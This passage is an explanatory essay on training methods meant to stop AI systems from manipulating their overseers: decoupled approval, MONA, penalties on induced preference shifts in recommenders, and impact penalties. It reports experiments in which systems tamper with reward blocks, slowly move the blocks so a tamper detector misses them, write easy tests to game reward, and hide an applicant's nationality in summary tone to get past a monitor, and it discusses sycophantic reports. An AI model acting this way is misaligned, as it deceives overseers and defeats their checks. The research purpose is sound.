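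Suppose an assistant drafts plain and soothing reports equally often, and the overseer normally gives plain drafts 6 points and soothing ones 5. Receiving a soothing report puts her in a good mood, which adds 3 points to the next rating she gives. If she rates that same report, soothing reports score 8 and plain ones 6, so the assistant learns to write soothing reports. If she instead rates a separate draft, her good mood raises the average score of both kinds by 1.5 points. Plain drafts then average 7.5 and soothing ones 6.5, so the assistant learns to write plainly.

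Uesato and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated 3D world where a system collects apples. Its feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which it can push around to give itself a better score. They counted the episodes in which the system tampered with the blocks:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
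| Approval of the action taken (two versions) | 26%, 18% | 9.5, 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action (two versions) | 12%, 6% | 11.9, 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from feedback it can't reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row gives the rate at which a system disturbs the blocks by accident, and the better version of decoupled approval matches that rate. Penalizing detected tampering didn't help. A system trained with that penalty tampered in 84% of episodes and learned to move the blocks a little at a time, so that the detector often missed it.

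The method doesn't require a model of the person, but the proof assumes that tampering shifts all ratings by the same amount. A good mood might do that, but a change in what the overseer values would raise some ratings more than others. Suppose reading soothing reports makes her like them more, so that only soothing drafts get the 3 extra points. Those drafts now average 6.5 and plain ones 6, so the assistant still learns to soothe her. The method also can't help if the draft she is rating misleads her while she reads it. The experiment didn't test this with a human reader, because a neural network supplied the approval.

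### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A newer method deals with influence that builds up over several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a group that includes Rohin Shah, train a system to maximize only the reward for its current step. An ordinary system learns to take actions that pay off later. With MONA, the system still learns to do useful groundwork, but only because the overseer approves of steps that she expects to be useful. The two objectives are

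- ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval of this step

The overseer has to base her approval on what she predicts, not on what happens afterwards. If an assistant wrote a report this week to make her lenient next week, ordinary training would eventually reinforce the report. MONA would reinforce it only if she thought in advance that it was a good idea.

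Farquhar, Varma and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which let it earn high rewards with bad code. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

In another setting, a language model summarized a loan application without naming the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that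 looked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality. In the remaining setting, a simple grid, a system could block a camera to collect a reward twice. It did so after ordinary training, but not with MONA.

The benefit disappeared when approval depended on results. In the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the outcome served as the approval for the summary. The model soon learned to pass nationality to the copy through the tone of its summaries.

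MONA doesn't require the system to have a model of the overseer, because she supplies the foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that the system has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it does have an incentive to control her approval of its current step. It could gain by making her believe that a bad report is useful. They say that MONA can't fix sycophancy, which needs only one flattering answer. Training therefore no longer rewards our assistant for a plan to wear her down over fifty weeks, but it can still reward each of its fifty reports for pleasing her when she reads it. The tests by Krueger and colleagues also showed that selecting among short-sighted learners can bring back an incentive that short-sightedness was supposed to remove.

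The method also rules out good plans that the overseer can't recognize as good. The MONA paper gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. The paper, from early 2025, says that the systems of the time probably didn't need MONA, and recommends better monitoring instead.

### Training a model of users in order to protect them

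The opposite approach is to build a detailed model of people and use it to measure a system's influence. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained a neural network on records of what users saw and chose, so that it could predict how a new recommender would change their preferences.

They then trained recommenders on these simulated people and penalized the recommenders for changing preferences in ways they hadn't classified as safe. To calculate the penalty, they scored each chosen item by the user's current preferences, by her initial preferences, and by the preferences she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. A recommender that changes what people want can do well on the first score but tends to do badly on the other two.

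Carroll and colleagues had to test this on invented users, because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences. They trained some recommenders directly on the invented users and others on the network's imitation of them, then scored all of them on the invented users:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the users, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
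| Trained on the users, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Trained on the imitation, no penalty | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 |
| Trained on the imitation, with penalty | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

The penalty lowered engagement somewhat but greatly reduced the harmful-looking changes, and training on the imitation worked almost as well as training on the users themselves. The imitation was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. Its estimate of the total for the unpenalized recommender trained on it was 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. Both penalized recommenders still scored above both unpenalized ones, but a designer who relied on the absolute numbers would have underestimated the problem.

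This is the best evidence here that a model of people can help a system limit its influence, but it also supports Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about such models. The recommenders in the third and fourth rows learned from the same imitation and differed only in the penalty, yet the one in the third row learned to change users' preferences. If a company trained a model of its users in order to protect them, the company and any system with access to that model would have everything they needed to manipulate those users.

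Real users would also be harder to model. Carroll and colleagues assumed they knew how preferences lead to choices, and their users' preferences changed according to a fairly simple rule. Real people also change their preferences because they learn about the world.

### Can an impact penalty tell informing from manipulating?

Carroll and colleagues borrowed the idea of a safe baseline from research on side effects. Designers can apply the idea more generally with an impact penalty, which reduces a system's reward the further its actions move the world from some baseline. They might hope this would discourage manipulation without anyone having to define it.

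But informing someone can change her beliefs more than manipulating her does. Suppose the overseer thinks a project has a 70% chance of finishing on time, but the facts justify only 30%. Seeing the raw test results would lower her estimate to 30%.

| Report | Her estimate afterwards | Distance from silence | Distance from the raw results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0 | 40 |
| Honest summary | 30% | 40 | 0 |
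| Soothing summary | 80% | 10 | 50 |

If the baseline is silence, the honest summary gets four times the penalty of the soothing one, and saying nothing gets none. The honest summary gets the smallest penalty if the baseline is instead her estimate after reading the raw results. The size of the change in her estimate is therefore not enough to identify manipulation, because the penalties depend mostly on the choice of baseline.

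Suppose the assistant discovers a security hole that doesn't show up in the test results, and explaining it would rightly lower her estimate from 30% to 15%. Even with a good baseline, the penalty discourages the assistant from telling her. Carroll and colleagues accept this kind of drawback in their own method, which also penalizes harmless changes that nobody has listed as safe. They add that a penalty based only on initial preferences would reward a system for keeping people as they are.

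A penalty on beliefs also doesn't depend on how a report produced them. One report might lower the overseer's estimate to 30% by listing the tests that failed. Another might do it with a frightening story about a different company's project, which has no bearing on this one. Both reports get the same penalty, although only the first gives her a reason for her new estimate. To tell them apart, the designers could check what else she learned, for example by asking her which tests failed, or they could change the facts and see whether her estimate changes to match. They could run those checks with test readers and leave the deployed assistant without a model of anyone, but they would have to repeat them whenever the assistant began to write a new kind of report.
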